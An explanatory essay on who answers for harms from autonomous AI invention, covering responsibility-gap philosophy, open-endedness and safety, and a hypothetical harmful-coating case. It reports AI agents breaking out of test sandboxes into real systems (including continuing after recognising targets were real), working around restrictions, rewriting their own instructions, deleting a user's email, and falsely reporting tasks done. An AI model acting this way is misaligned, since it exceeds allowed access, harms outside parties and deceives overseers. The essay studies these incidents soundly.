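# Human responsibility and oversight for autonomous AI invention

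## What autonomous AI invention is, and what it means to answer for it

In autonomous AI invention, an AI system creates new designs, results, methods or products and chooses most of the steps itself. A person may still choose the problem and review the result. In the most autonomous form, called undirected invention, no human sets the specific problem or reviews the result before someone uses it. Most of these systems are AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with tools such as code, web access or laboratory equipment.

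By December 2026, AI systems had helped prove the Riemann hypothesis and had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, both famous open problems in mathematics. In each case, the proof-checking software Lean accepted the central result. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) covers the Poincaré result.

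How much people contribute to such work varies widely. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast from Quanta Magazine. The mathematician Levent Alpöge spent months guiding Anthropic's model Claude towards the Riemann proof, while most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. So a reader who knows only that an AI system produced something knows little about how much a person decided along the way.

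### Four kinds of system

Ross King, whose team built an early robot scientist, sorts these systems into four kinds in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

An AI scientific assistant helps with particular tasks, such as searching papers, analysing data or writing code, under close human direction. The person chooses the question, supplies the material and judges the answer. Alpöge's work with Claude is a current example, though it fits only loosely because the model contributed far more than a literature search would.

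An agentic research system plans and runs a whole chain of computer-based research. A person states a goal and usually provides the data and tools, and the system picks the steps. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a team of agents that runs complex simulations of materials from start to finish.

In a self-driving laboratory, the loop includes physical experiments. Software selects an experiment, robots perform it, and the software uses the measurements to select the next one. People set the objective, the actions the machines may take and the safety boundaries beforehand. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) reported in November on such a laboratory at the University of Nottingham. These laboratories can run around the clock, and often the main work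 left to people is repair, as in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026).

King reserves the term "AI scientist" for a system that also forms hypotheses, designs experiments to distinguish between them and revises its conclusions. His robot Adam did this in the 2000s, within a narrow area of yeast genetics. The closest system today may be the agent that Bai, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Toronto describe in *Self-Building Labs*. It works out which controls and procedures a laboratory lacks, builds them, and tests them in simulation before physical trials. In one experiment it took 96 reaction wells through 19 robotic stages to make quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. Researchers still set the goals and approved the plans. In his August 2026 survey, King finds no system that matches a first-rate human scientist in breadth, depth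 and open-ended autonomy.

King also grades autonomy from 0 to 5, according to how much is left for people to do. At Level 3, a system closes the experimental loop on a question that humans have set. At Level 4, it devises its own subsidiary questions, and humans supply only "high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points". At Level 5, it also finds the important problems, and nobody intervenes in the discovery process. The scale measures only human involvement, so a Level 3 system may make a more important discovery than a Level 5 system.

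Undirected invention can happen before Level 5, because a company can run a Level 4 system without the limits and the review points.

### The coating case

In a hypothetical case of autonomous AI invention, a firm sets up an AI agent on top of a model that another company trained. It gives the agent a budget, access to a contract laboratory (one that runs experiments for paying customers) and instructions to find something to sell. The agent chooses industrial coatings and designs a new one. Nobody reviews the design. A second firm sells the coating, and a year later it injures workers.

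It is unclear from the case whether a competent chemist reading the formula would have spotted the danger. This matters a good deal, for reasons explained later.

The invented part of this example is that no person reviews the work, and its other elements are fairly ordinary. The 2025–26 *Impact Report* of the Acceleration Consortium, a research network at the University of Toronto, lists AI and automation tools for product formulation, made with personal care companies, among the network's results. It also mentions a spinout company that finds new cooling fluids for data centres roughly 100 times faster than conventional methods. King describes commercial "cloud laboratories" that take instructions through a software interface and send back data.

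At least six parties stand between the model and the injury. Each knows something different, and each can change something different.

| Party | In the coating case | What it probably knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | The model's general weaknesses, but nothing about this job | Training, built-in refusals, terms of access |
| System builder | Whoever connected the model to the budget and the laboratory, perhaps the firm's own engineers | Which tools the agent can reach and which actions need approval | Permissions, spending limits, activity logs, the means of stopping the agent |
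| Operator | The firm that wrote the brief | The goal, and the fact that nobody is reviewing the results | The brief, the review, the decision to let the design go to market |
| Laboratory | The contract laboratory | The samples and tests that the agent ordered | Whether to query or refuse an order |
| Seller | The second firm | The formula, the customers and the likely conditions of use | Further testing, warnings, recall |
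| User | The employer that buys the coating, and its workers | How workers apply the coating in practice, and the first symptoms | Ventilation, protective equipment, complaints |

Because knowledge and control are spread out like this, King thinks it too simple to hold only the scientist who presses the final button responsible. In the coating case, nobody presses one. He thinks a party's responsibility should depend on how much control it had over the action, whether it knew of the risk or could reasonably have foreseen it, its capacity to prevent the harm, and its existing formal duties.

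The operator looks bad on that test. It wrote the brief, knew that there was no review, and could have paid a chemist to read the formula. The developer is harder to judge. It may have known that its model tends to overlook toxicity, or it may have had no reason to expect anyone to use the model for chemistry.

As a practical remedy, King proposes that an institution draw up a "responsibility map" before it switches the system on. The map names who may authorise each class of experiment, who monitors the work, who can suspend it, who verifies the conclusions, who investigates and reports failures, and who is legally and ethically accountable. If the firm in the coating case had drawn one up, it would have noticed that nobody was assigned to verify the conclusions.

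### Five things that "responsible" can mean

Arguments about AI and responsibility often go wrong because "responsibility" can mean several different relations, and a party can have one without the others.

Causing harm is a question of fact and doesn't depend on what anyone knew or intended. The agent's design and the seller's deliveries both helped to cause the injuries. To deserve blame, a person must also have done something wrong without a good excuse, such as unavoidable ignorance.

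Owing an explanation is different again. It is the core of accountability, which is the duty of an identified party to explain what happened, face judgement on it and bear consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) argues that accountability requires a forum that can request information from the party, discuss it with them and impose a sanction. He uses the example of Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 that bound the king of England. Twenty-five elected barons formed the forum, any four of them could bring a complaint to the king, and they could use military force if he gave no redress. Without that force, the barons would have had only a right to ask questions, which in Kun's view would not be accountability. He finds that people mostly cannot question today's AI systems, let alone sanction them. In practice, the forum has to turn to the people who develop and operate the system.

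Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to suffer a penalty for it. The law imposes it in two main ways. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, so it is fairly close to blame. Strict liability applies whether or not the party took reasonable care, so a company can owe the injured workers money without having done anything blameworthy.

Unlike the other four, which concern what has already happened, the duty to prevent harm applies before anyone is hurt. If the coating had turned out to be harmless, the operator would owe nobody compensation, but it would still have failed in this duty by releasing an unexamined chemical product.

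### Matthias's argument

Can an AI system cause harm for which nobody deserves blame? The best-known argument that it can comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The title names a situation in which an AI system causes harm and nobody can fairly hold any human responsible. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose otherwise.
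2. With ordinary machines, either the manufacturer or the operator usually meets that condition.
3. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is running, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody meets the condition.
5. Society must either do without such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

Matthias thought it was unrealistic to do without them. He considered planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis too complicated for simpler programs that people could verify.

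Step 2 depends on the role of operating manuals. A manual describes what the machine will do, and this transfers control to the operator. An operator who then runs the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Matthias gives the example of a candle, whose "manual" everyone knows. You are at fault if you burn your house down with one, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

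For step 3 he traces how programmers gradually lost control over their programs. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every instruction. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only check it by testing. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, reduces control further when the trials happen while the machine is in use. Mistakes are then part of how the machine works, and the maker has to permit them. Finally, agents act where their makers can't see them.

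In one of his examples, a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. We blame no one, and society absorbs the loss. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned about Martian terrain since landing. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no bad command, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the fatal judgement rested on experience the machine gathered later. In another example, a robot pet discovers that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child. This example comes closest to invention, because the machine has found a new way to serve its objective that nobody asked for.

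Requiring a person to supervise a machine can defeat the purpose of using it. Matthias gives the example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If an expert had to be there to confirm each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. He adds that some machines have more information than their operators or act too fast for them. This applies fairly directly to invention, since a firm lets an agent explore thousands of formulas because its chemists can't explore that many themselves.

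The argument is strongest when applied to a particular act (the hole, the gallop, the choice of this coating) and weaker when applied to the earlier decision to put the machine to work. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer of learning elevators might still be responsible for selling them without proper warning of the dangers, but calls this "a different point". It may be the main point in the coating case, because anybody could have predicted that an agent with a laboratory and no reviewer might eventually design something harmful, even though nobody could have predicted the formula.

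The model inside a present-day agent usually keeps the same internal settings from one job to the next, unlike the machines Matthias described, which rewrote themselves in use. I doubt that this makes the agent's behavior predictable, though, because an agent with fixed settings and a brief as loose as "find something saleable" can still take its work in almost any direction.

### Four gaps instead of one

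Matthias wrote about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that blame is only one of four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

Matthias's culpability gap arises when people contribute to a harmful outcome but each has a legitimate excuse. One example is an avoidable road crash involving an automated car, where the driver, the manufacturer, several software companies and a regulator all helped shape the system, but none could have predicted or prevented the crash alone. Large bureaucracies and corporations produced the same result long before machine learning. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and AI adds opacity to it.

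A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer explain their own actions to others. A doctor who relies on an AI diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient the reasons for it. The public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe citizens explanations. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion can pass to programmers and data analysts, often at private contractors. The public can do little to examine their work.

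The fourth, the active responsibility gap, arises when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a technology manager who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that their bad effects are not her business.

Whether the coating case has a culpability gap depends on whether a chemist would have seen the danger at once, which was left open above. If so, the operator has a poor excuse. There is a moral accountability gap if nobody at either firm can say why the agent chose this formula. A public accountability gap would appear only if, for example, a safety agency had cleared the coating with software that it could not explain. But the active responsibility gap exists from the first day because the firm treated checking the design as nobody's job, and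 it does not depend on the agent being hard to explain.

Two of the five meanings of "responsible", causation and compensation, have no gap of their own on this list. Causation doesn't need one, because establishing the coating's effects on the workers is a job for doctors and chemists. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci treat compensation as one of the purposes of blame, and they warn against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules alone could settle the matter. Under strict liability, every injured worker might be paid, and there might still be nobody who can explain the design or who feels bound to check the next one.

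There are five main views on what to do about this. The first is that a human is already responsible under existing law, because some person or company chose to run the agent, sell the product or skip the check. The second is that a human must stay in control of the work, so that an informed person can always answer for it. The third is that developers should pay for harm even when they are not at fault, which is known as strict liability. The fourth is that governments should check AI research systems before harm occurs. The fifth is that responsibility should be shared among the people and companies involved, or borne by the AI system itself.

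## Why undirected AI invention produces results nobody intended

The five views differ partly on what the people involved could have foreseen, which is easier to judge if we know how unintended results usually come about. They arise in five main ways, and a single job can involve several of them.

### A loose goal met in an unwanted way

When a person describes a goal incompletely, the system may satisfy the description instead of the intention. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the dirt it collects. Without malfunctioning, the robot might discover that it can earn a high reward by puncturing its own bag and picking up the same dirt forever.

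Human employees usually fill such gaps themselves. Someone whose boss asks for a saleable product assumes it shouldn't poison anyone. An AI agent may well have learned the same assumption from human writing, but whoever writes the brief can't count on it.

In July 2026 this kind of gap led an AI model to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic had set its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to think up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model filled in the tip form and wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive,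 but did not cover ordinary forms.

The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the website's records marked it as spam and it never reached the police. But the police didn't learn of it until Anthropic told them in October, more than eleven weeks later. A longer list of forbidden actions would have prevented this tip, but it would still have had gaps, because the person who writes such a list has to think of every harmful action beforehand.

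Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several other kinds of unintended action, including one in which Claude obtained data that a website offered only for a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. It attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. That is more worrying than the police form, where the designers had forgotten a rule.

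The most serious incident of this sort happened at OpenAI, also in July 2026. To measure how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, the company had deliberately reduced their usual refusals. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they reached the internet and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. They also entered four accounts on other online services. OpenAI (2026) describes the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. The attack ran from July 9 to July 13 and consisted of 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

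Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI came forward publicly five days later. Until then, the public could not hold anyone accountable because it did not know whom to question.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. The tests asked the models to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, with no limits on where to look. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake made this false. In the most damaging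 incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic found these incidents in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is probably a little low because the search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, and describes a wider scan of roughly 481 million transcripts that found nothing else as serious.

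Anthropic initially said in July that the faulty setup had mostly caused the incidents, because the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. This explains much of what happened, but in all four runs of the most damaging incident, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real and continued the attack. A newer model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that test, so a faulty connection can't have been the cause.

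There is little sign in any of this that the models had aims of their own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) concluded that both companies' models had stayed focused on the tests they were working on. Gan, an expert Chan quoted for the Associated Press, thought we should expect actions that "technically satisfy the objective, but fall outside our intended scope". But the security tests are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use, because the models were asked to break into systems, with safeguards off.

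### Search that rewards novelty

Some designers give their systems even less direction than a loose goal would, by rewarding them for producing things unlike anything they have produced before. Such a system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can still learn from.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used formal definition of open-endedness and illustrates it with a system that designs aircraft. The system is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who would find the designs both new and instructive. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which would find them new but could learn nothing from them, or for a vastly superior alien, which might understand them at once and find nothing new.

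Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this definition to analyse safety. In their notation, slightly simplified, Aᵤ is the system's output at time u, and Mₜ is what the observer has learned from all the outputs up to time t. The loss L(Mₜ, Aᵤ) measures how badly the observer predicts Aᵤ from that knowledge, and E is the expected, or average, value.

The system is **novel** if, for every t and every later u, there is a still later v such that

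E[L(Mₜ, Aᵥ)] > E[L(Mₜ, Aᵤ)]

In words, if you stop learning today, there will always be some future output that you predict even worse than the ones before it.

It is **learnable** if, for all t < u < v,

E[L(Mᵤ, Aᵥ)] < E[L(Mₜ, Aᵥ)]

You can predict any future output better if you watch for longer. Suppose that someone who stops studying the AI's designs in January has an expected loss of 2 when predicting February's design and 3 when predicting June's. If she had continued until May, her expected loss on June's might have been 2 instead. She would still predict some later design less accurately, so she would have more to learn.

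Both conditions are needed to exclude random noise. Hughes and colleagues consider a television that shows only static. A viewer soon learns the statistical pattern, and after that nothing is new. If somebody keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, there is always something new, but earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

#### How a safety approval can expire

To bring in safety, Sheth and colleagues add a measure of harm, h, which is zero for a harmless output and higher for a worse one. The estimated risk of a future output, given what the observer knows today, is

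Rₜ(Aᵤ) = E[h(Aᵤ) | Mₜ]

The output is acceptably safe if this risk is no higher than a chosen limit, ε. An approval fails over time if there are a later u and a still later v for which

Rₜ(Aᵤ) ≤ ε, but Rₜ(Aᵥ) > ε

Suppose h is 1 if a new design seriously injures someone and 0 if it doesn't, so that the risk is the probability of a serious injury. A firm sets its limit at 0.01, or one in 100. It estimates the risk of next month's design at 0.002, or one in 500, and approves the system. For a design that the system will produce next year, today's estimate is 0.03, three times the limit. The approval is therefore justified only for next month's design, even if nothing in the system breaks.

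The firm can make both estimates today. If it calculates only the first and then lets the system run for a year, that is partly an ordinary management failure. Novelty makes the second estimate less certain. Predictions based on today's knowledge become less accurate for some later outputs, so the true risk next year might be far below or far above 0.03.

The limit also applies to each output separately, so it doesn't cap the combined risk from a system that produces many. If an agent made 50 designs, each with an independent 0.002 chance of seriously injuring somebody, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10%.

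Novelty alone doesn't imply harm. The measure h appears in neither condition for open-endedness, and a system that finds new strategies for a board game could satisfy both conditions forever without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues similarly accept that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment, a mismatch between a system's behaviour and human values. The argument from novelty to danger also assumes that some of the unfamiliar outputs are harmful and that nothing filters them out, which seems a safe assumption for industrial chemicals.

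The definition also helps explain what is wrong in the coating case. Learnability benefits only an observer who examines the designs, and the firm never does. The firm still knows only what it knew when it switched the agent on, while the designs may move further and further from that knowledge. If a chemist had read each design as it appeared, the firm would at least have had an up-to-date estimate of the risk.

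Hughes and colleagues judged in 2024 that AI models trained on fixed collections of data were not open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn everything in the data. Sheth and colleagues place current agents somewhere between a fixed model and a fully open-ended system. They say that memory and the ability to change its own instructions make an agent more open-ended.

#### Creativity and control

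Rewarding novelty also gives designers less control over the results. Ecoffet and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three things. The ideal objective is everything the designer wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards, and the agent incentives are the tendencies the resulting agents develop.

In conventional machine learning, the explicit incentive closely matches the ideal objective. For example, someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will produce creative results, much as a government writes the rules of an economy without knowing which companies will emerge.

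Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution, which rewarded survival and reproduction but eventually produced humans who use birth control. Human desires once served reproduction fairly well but later diverged from it. Ecoffet and colleagues don't see this as simply a failure, since they think much of what people value, such as justice and deep intellectual work, exists because humans stopped serving evolution's incentive. By the same logic, a designer who required every product of a search to serve the search's explicit incentive might lose the best products as well as the worst.

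They then imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The open society is likely to discover more, but its discoveries may include more effective weapons. The controlled society may make hardly any progress. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement between these two.

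They also leave open how predictable such a search can be. Small changes at the start may have large effects much later, so probably nobody can predict the details, but higher-level patterns may let people predict the kind of thing that will emerge. Knowing the kind may well be enough to make people responsible, as it arguably is in the coating case.

### Instructions lost or rewritten during long work

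An agent can also lose a good instruction partway through a job. A user of OpenClaw, open-source software for running personal AI agents, had told an agent to ask for confirmation before acting on a real email inbox. An agent's working memory fills up on a long job, so the software condenses the record to make room, and in this case the instruction was lost. The agent continued its task and began deleting the user's email, and the user couldn't stop it remotely, according to Sheth and colleagues.

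The safeguard was vulnerable because it was a sentence in the same memory as everything else. No attacker was involved, and nobody had written a careless brief. The safeguard would have survived if the email account itself had required a click from the user before deleting anything. Adding that kind of requirement is the responsibility of whoever connects an agent to its tools, which in the coating case is the system builder.

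Agents can also rewrite their own instructions. Sheth and colleagues describe another OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. OpenClaw users can also install "Self-Evolve" add-ons, which let an agent change its instructions and memory without asking.

This makes part of Matthias's argument about machines that change their own rules relevant again. Even if an agent's model stays fixed, the agent may be able to edit its own instructions, so a month after an operator approves them, it may be following rather different ones. However, these are isolated reports and don't show how common the problem is.

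### Agents that set one another off

Several agents can produce a bad result together even if each one behaves acceptably. Suppose one agent designs coatings and another scores them for durability and drying time. The designer keeps whatever scores well. After thousands of rounds, they might settle on an ingredient that makes the coating dry very fast but damages people's lungs, because toxicity was never part of the score. Sheth and colleagues warn that such interactions are particularly hard to predict when the agents keep adapting to each other.

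The best evidence on groups of agents comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). They ran six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, with email accounts, lasting memory, chat channels and the ability to run commands. Two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

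The paper presents 11 case studies of failures. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, consumed resources without limit and passed unsafe practices to one another. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. One agent had no tool for deleting an email it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its entire email program and did not properly verify that the sensitive information was gone.

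Shapira and colleagues designed their study to find failures, and a single example was enough to establish that a failure could occur. The study therefore doesn't measure how often failures occur. They also report some unsuccessful attacks, including an attempt to manipulate an agent socially.

The study is weak evidence about undirected work, because people started most of the agents' actions and gave most of the high-level direction. The software let agents schedule tasks for themselves, but this feature was unreliable, and the agents rarely used it without explicit instructions. They tended to ask for detailed guidance even when told to act on their own. The study is stronger evidence that agents mishandle authority.

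### Useful discoveries that can also do harm

In the four routes so far, something goes wrong with the goal, the search, the instructions or the interaction. But a system can also discover something dangerous while doing exactly what its users want, because much of the knowledge that helps make a good product also helps make a harmful one, which is known as dual use.

In the classic example, from 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues in drug discovery tested whether someone could misuse the kind of model that designs medicines. In under six hours, their model proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic. Nobody made the molecules. Hughes and colleagues cite the experiment as a warning about undirected, open-ended systems, although Urbina's team deliberately asked for toxic molecules.

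The 2022 system was a specialised model used by specialists, but general-purpose models can now do parts of such work. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported on tests in which Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, while operating a computer, sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts. Anthropic rated the risk from its models' largely autonomous actions as low but not negligible.

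The other change is that self-driving laboratories and commercial cloud laboratories can now turn a machine's proposal into a physical sample with much less human effort. Hughes and colleagues had warned that dual-use dangers grow when an open-ended system can act immediately on what it finds.

A firm that can predict toxicity can also use that ability to screen its own products. If the firm in the coating case had included such a check, it might have rejected the formula without any human reading it.

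### The case for open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that not building open-ended systems would mean giving up the most important discoveries. They reason that an AI system with superhuman abilities would have to create new knowledge, as human societies do. It couldn't get all of it from a fixed collection of human writing, because the collection eventually runs out of surprises and people seldom record how they arrived at their ideas. The system would therefore have to generate its own experience by forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results.

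AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, improved by playing against itself and found strategies that human professionals would rarely have tried. The professionals then got better by studying those strategies. A program called POET developed a population of agents together with the simulated terrains they had to cross, and occasionally moved an agent to a different terrain. Some agents eventually crossed terrain that direct training could not teach them to cross. They had learned something useful on other terrains that nobody could have identified in advance.

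If useful stepping stones look irrelevant at first, a supervisor who approves only steps with an obvious purpose will block some of the best discoveries. This is the strongest reason to tolerate undirected search. Reviewing every intermediate formula would probably make the coating agent less effective.

People chose most of the problems behind the mathematical discoveries of 2026, even when they contributed only a single prompt. Evidently a system can discover a great deal while humans still decide what it works on. This weakens the case for removing people from the choice of problem, but it doesn't refute Hughes and colleagues, because the search for a proof may itself have to be wide and unguided.

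Sheth and colleagues believe that speed, novelty and safety unavoidably trade off, so that improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its registry of add-ons. This suggests a trade-off but doesn't prove that it is unavoidable. In mathematics, the Lean software can check an unfamiliar proof mechanically, so new results can come quickly without a matching loss of reliability. The trade-off is probably much harsher where checking is slow or expensive, such as when a firm needs to know what a coating does to people's lungs after a year.

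The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Sheth and colleagues mainly object to open-ended research without constraints where failures could be severe or irreversible, and don't want to restrict it broadly. Hughes and colleagues want people to understand and guide what these systems produce. They point out that once a system's outputs become too complex for humans to follow, the system is no longer learnable, and so no longer open-ended for humans.

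Their defence of open-endedness therefore supports letting the coating agent explore thousands of strange formulas, but not selling one that nobody has reviewed. A review before sale would barely restrict the search, though reviewers might not catch the danger. It also can't prevent damage done during the search itself. OpenAI's models, for example, were still looking for a solution when they broke into Hugging Face.

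### Which incidents involved invention

Most of the incidents above are examples of autonomous action, and an action can be harmful without producing anything new.

| Incident | Who set the task | Did the system produce a new design or discovery? | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | Anthropic set the type of task, and the model chose the particular one | No | The Philadelphia police, slightly |
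| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | Yes, previously unknown software flaws | Hugging Face and four accounts on other services |
| Intrusions reported by Anthropic in July | Anthropic and its testing partner | Hardly, since the methods were basic | Three organisations |
| Inbox deletion | The user | No | The user |
| Toxic molecules (2022) | The researchers | Yes, but only as proposals | Nobody |

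None of these cases is a full example of undirected invention that injured people. The police tip was the least directed, because no human had chosen the specific task or read the tip before it went out, but the model produced only a false statement rather than an invention. The toxic molecules were an invention, but humans had asked for them.

The closest real example to the coating case is the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had set the task, so the work was partly directed. But the models discovered previously unknown flaws and used them against an outside company before any human had reviewed the findings.

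## The view that existing law already finds a responsible human

People at OpenAI chose the test, reduced the models' usual refusals and started the run, though nobody there told the models to break into Hugging Face. On the first of the five views, decisions like these are enough to make somebody answerable, because an AI system is a tool that someone chose to build and someone chose to run. If nobody can predict what the system will do, running it is a risk, and on this view people are answerable for the risks they take with other people's safety.

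People who hold this view don't think AI needs a new kind of responsibility. Some are philosophers who deny that there is a responsibility gap or think one would do little harm. Others are lawyers and officials who want courts to apply the rules that already cover cars, factories and careless employees.

### Choosing to run something unpredictable

Matthias thought it unfair to hold people responsible for a machine they can't control. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook on AI, answers him with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure, loses control of the car and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment but is still responsible, because they knew a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and chose to drive.

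On this account, people are responsible for a harm if they helped cause it, could weigh their options and decide, and knew or should have known the relevant risks. Someone who drives through a red light can't plead ignorance of the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. People can be responsible even if they couldn't control what happened after their decision.

A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can't predict which mistake it will make. But the kinds of mistakes it could make, such as killing civilians, are familiar, and the commander accepts that risk by deploying the weapon. Similarly, the firm in the coating case couldn't have predicted the formula, but anyone who makes industrial chemicals knows they can be toxic.

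The example of the driver is less decisive than it looks, because blame would seem harsh if a doctor had declared the driver safe after ten years without a seizure. The chapter also concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. So the chapter shows that losing control doesn't create a gap by itself, but it doesn't show that AI never creates one.

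Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a gap can arise only when everybody involved took proper care and meant no harm. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. She can't predict what it will do, and it injures bystanders. She is clearly to blame because she was careless, and she would be more to blame if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone.

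Königs thinks this leaves people who believe in a responsibility gap with a dilemma. They can say that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, which is hard to believe. Or they can accept that it doesn't, but then they must describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. He finds that nobody has described such conduct.

Matthias could reply that autonomy makes blameless accidents more common. A careful maker can usually find an ordinary machine's faults beforehand, so an accident often points to carelessness. With a learning machine, a careful maker may test thoroughly and still miss the fault. More injuries then happen without anyone being to blame, even though no particular act has changed from blameworthy to blameless.

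Königs's argument works better against a different worry, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share, that people who can escape blame will stop trying to prevent harm. If responsibility gaps arise only when people take proper care, nobody can use a gap to excuse carelessness.

### Whether a gap would matter

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his reasoning. If we can trace a machine's action to a human, that human is responsible. If we can't, there is no suitable person to hold responsible and it is a mistake to demand one, so there is still no gap.

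The second half of this won't satisfy an injured worker, who still wants an explanation and compensation. *Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people routinely hold each other responsible without complete knowledge or control, but objects that he doesn't explain what justifies the practice. Its own explanation is that holding people responsible helps make them more responsible. That might justify blaming the coating firm even though it couldn't foresee the formula, because other firms would learn to look.

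The handbook chapter and Königs also argue that a gap, if one exists, need not be a serious problem. According to the chapter, we hold people responsible partly to prevent further harm and partly to show respect for victims, and we can often do both in other ways. A programmer can fix a hiring system that ignores women's applications without anybody accepting blame. A funeral can honour a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon. Königs suggests monuments or a minute's silence.

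Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that this makes no sense, because anyone who understands the words "responsibility" and "gap" can't be indifferent to a responsibility gap. That argument is mostly about words. A more practical objection is that a repair has to be somebody's job. The coating firm assigned nobody to check designs, so it might well assign nobody to fix the agent.

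In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener gives a better answer to Matthias by focusing on the duty to explain. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be appalling for him to shrug and say the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

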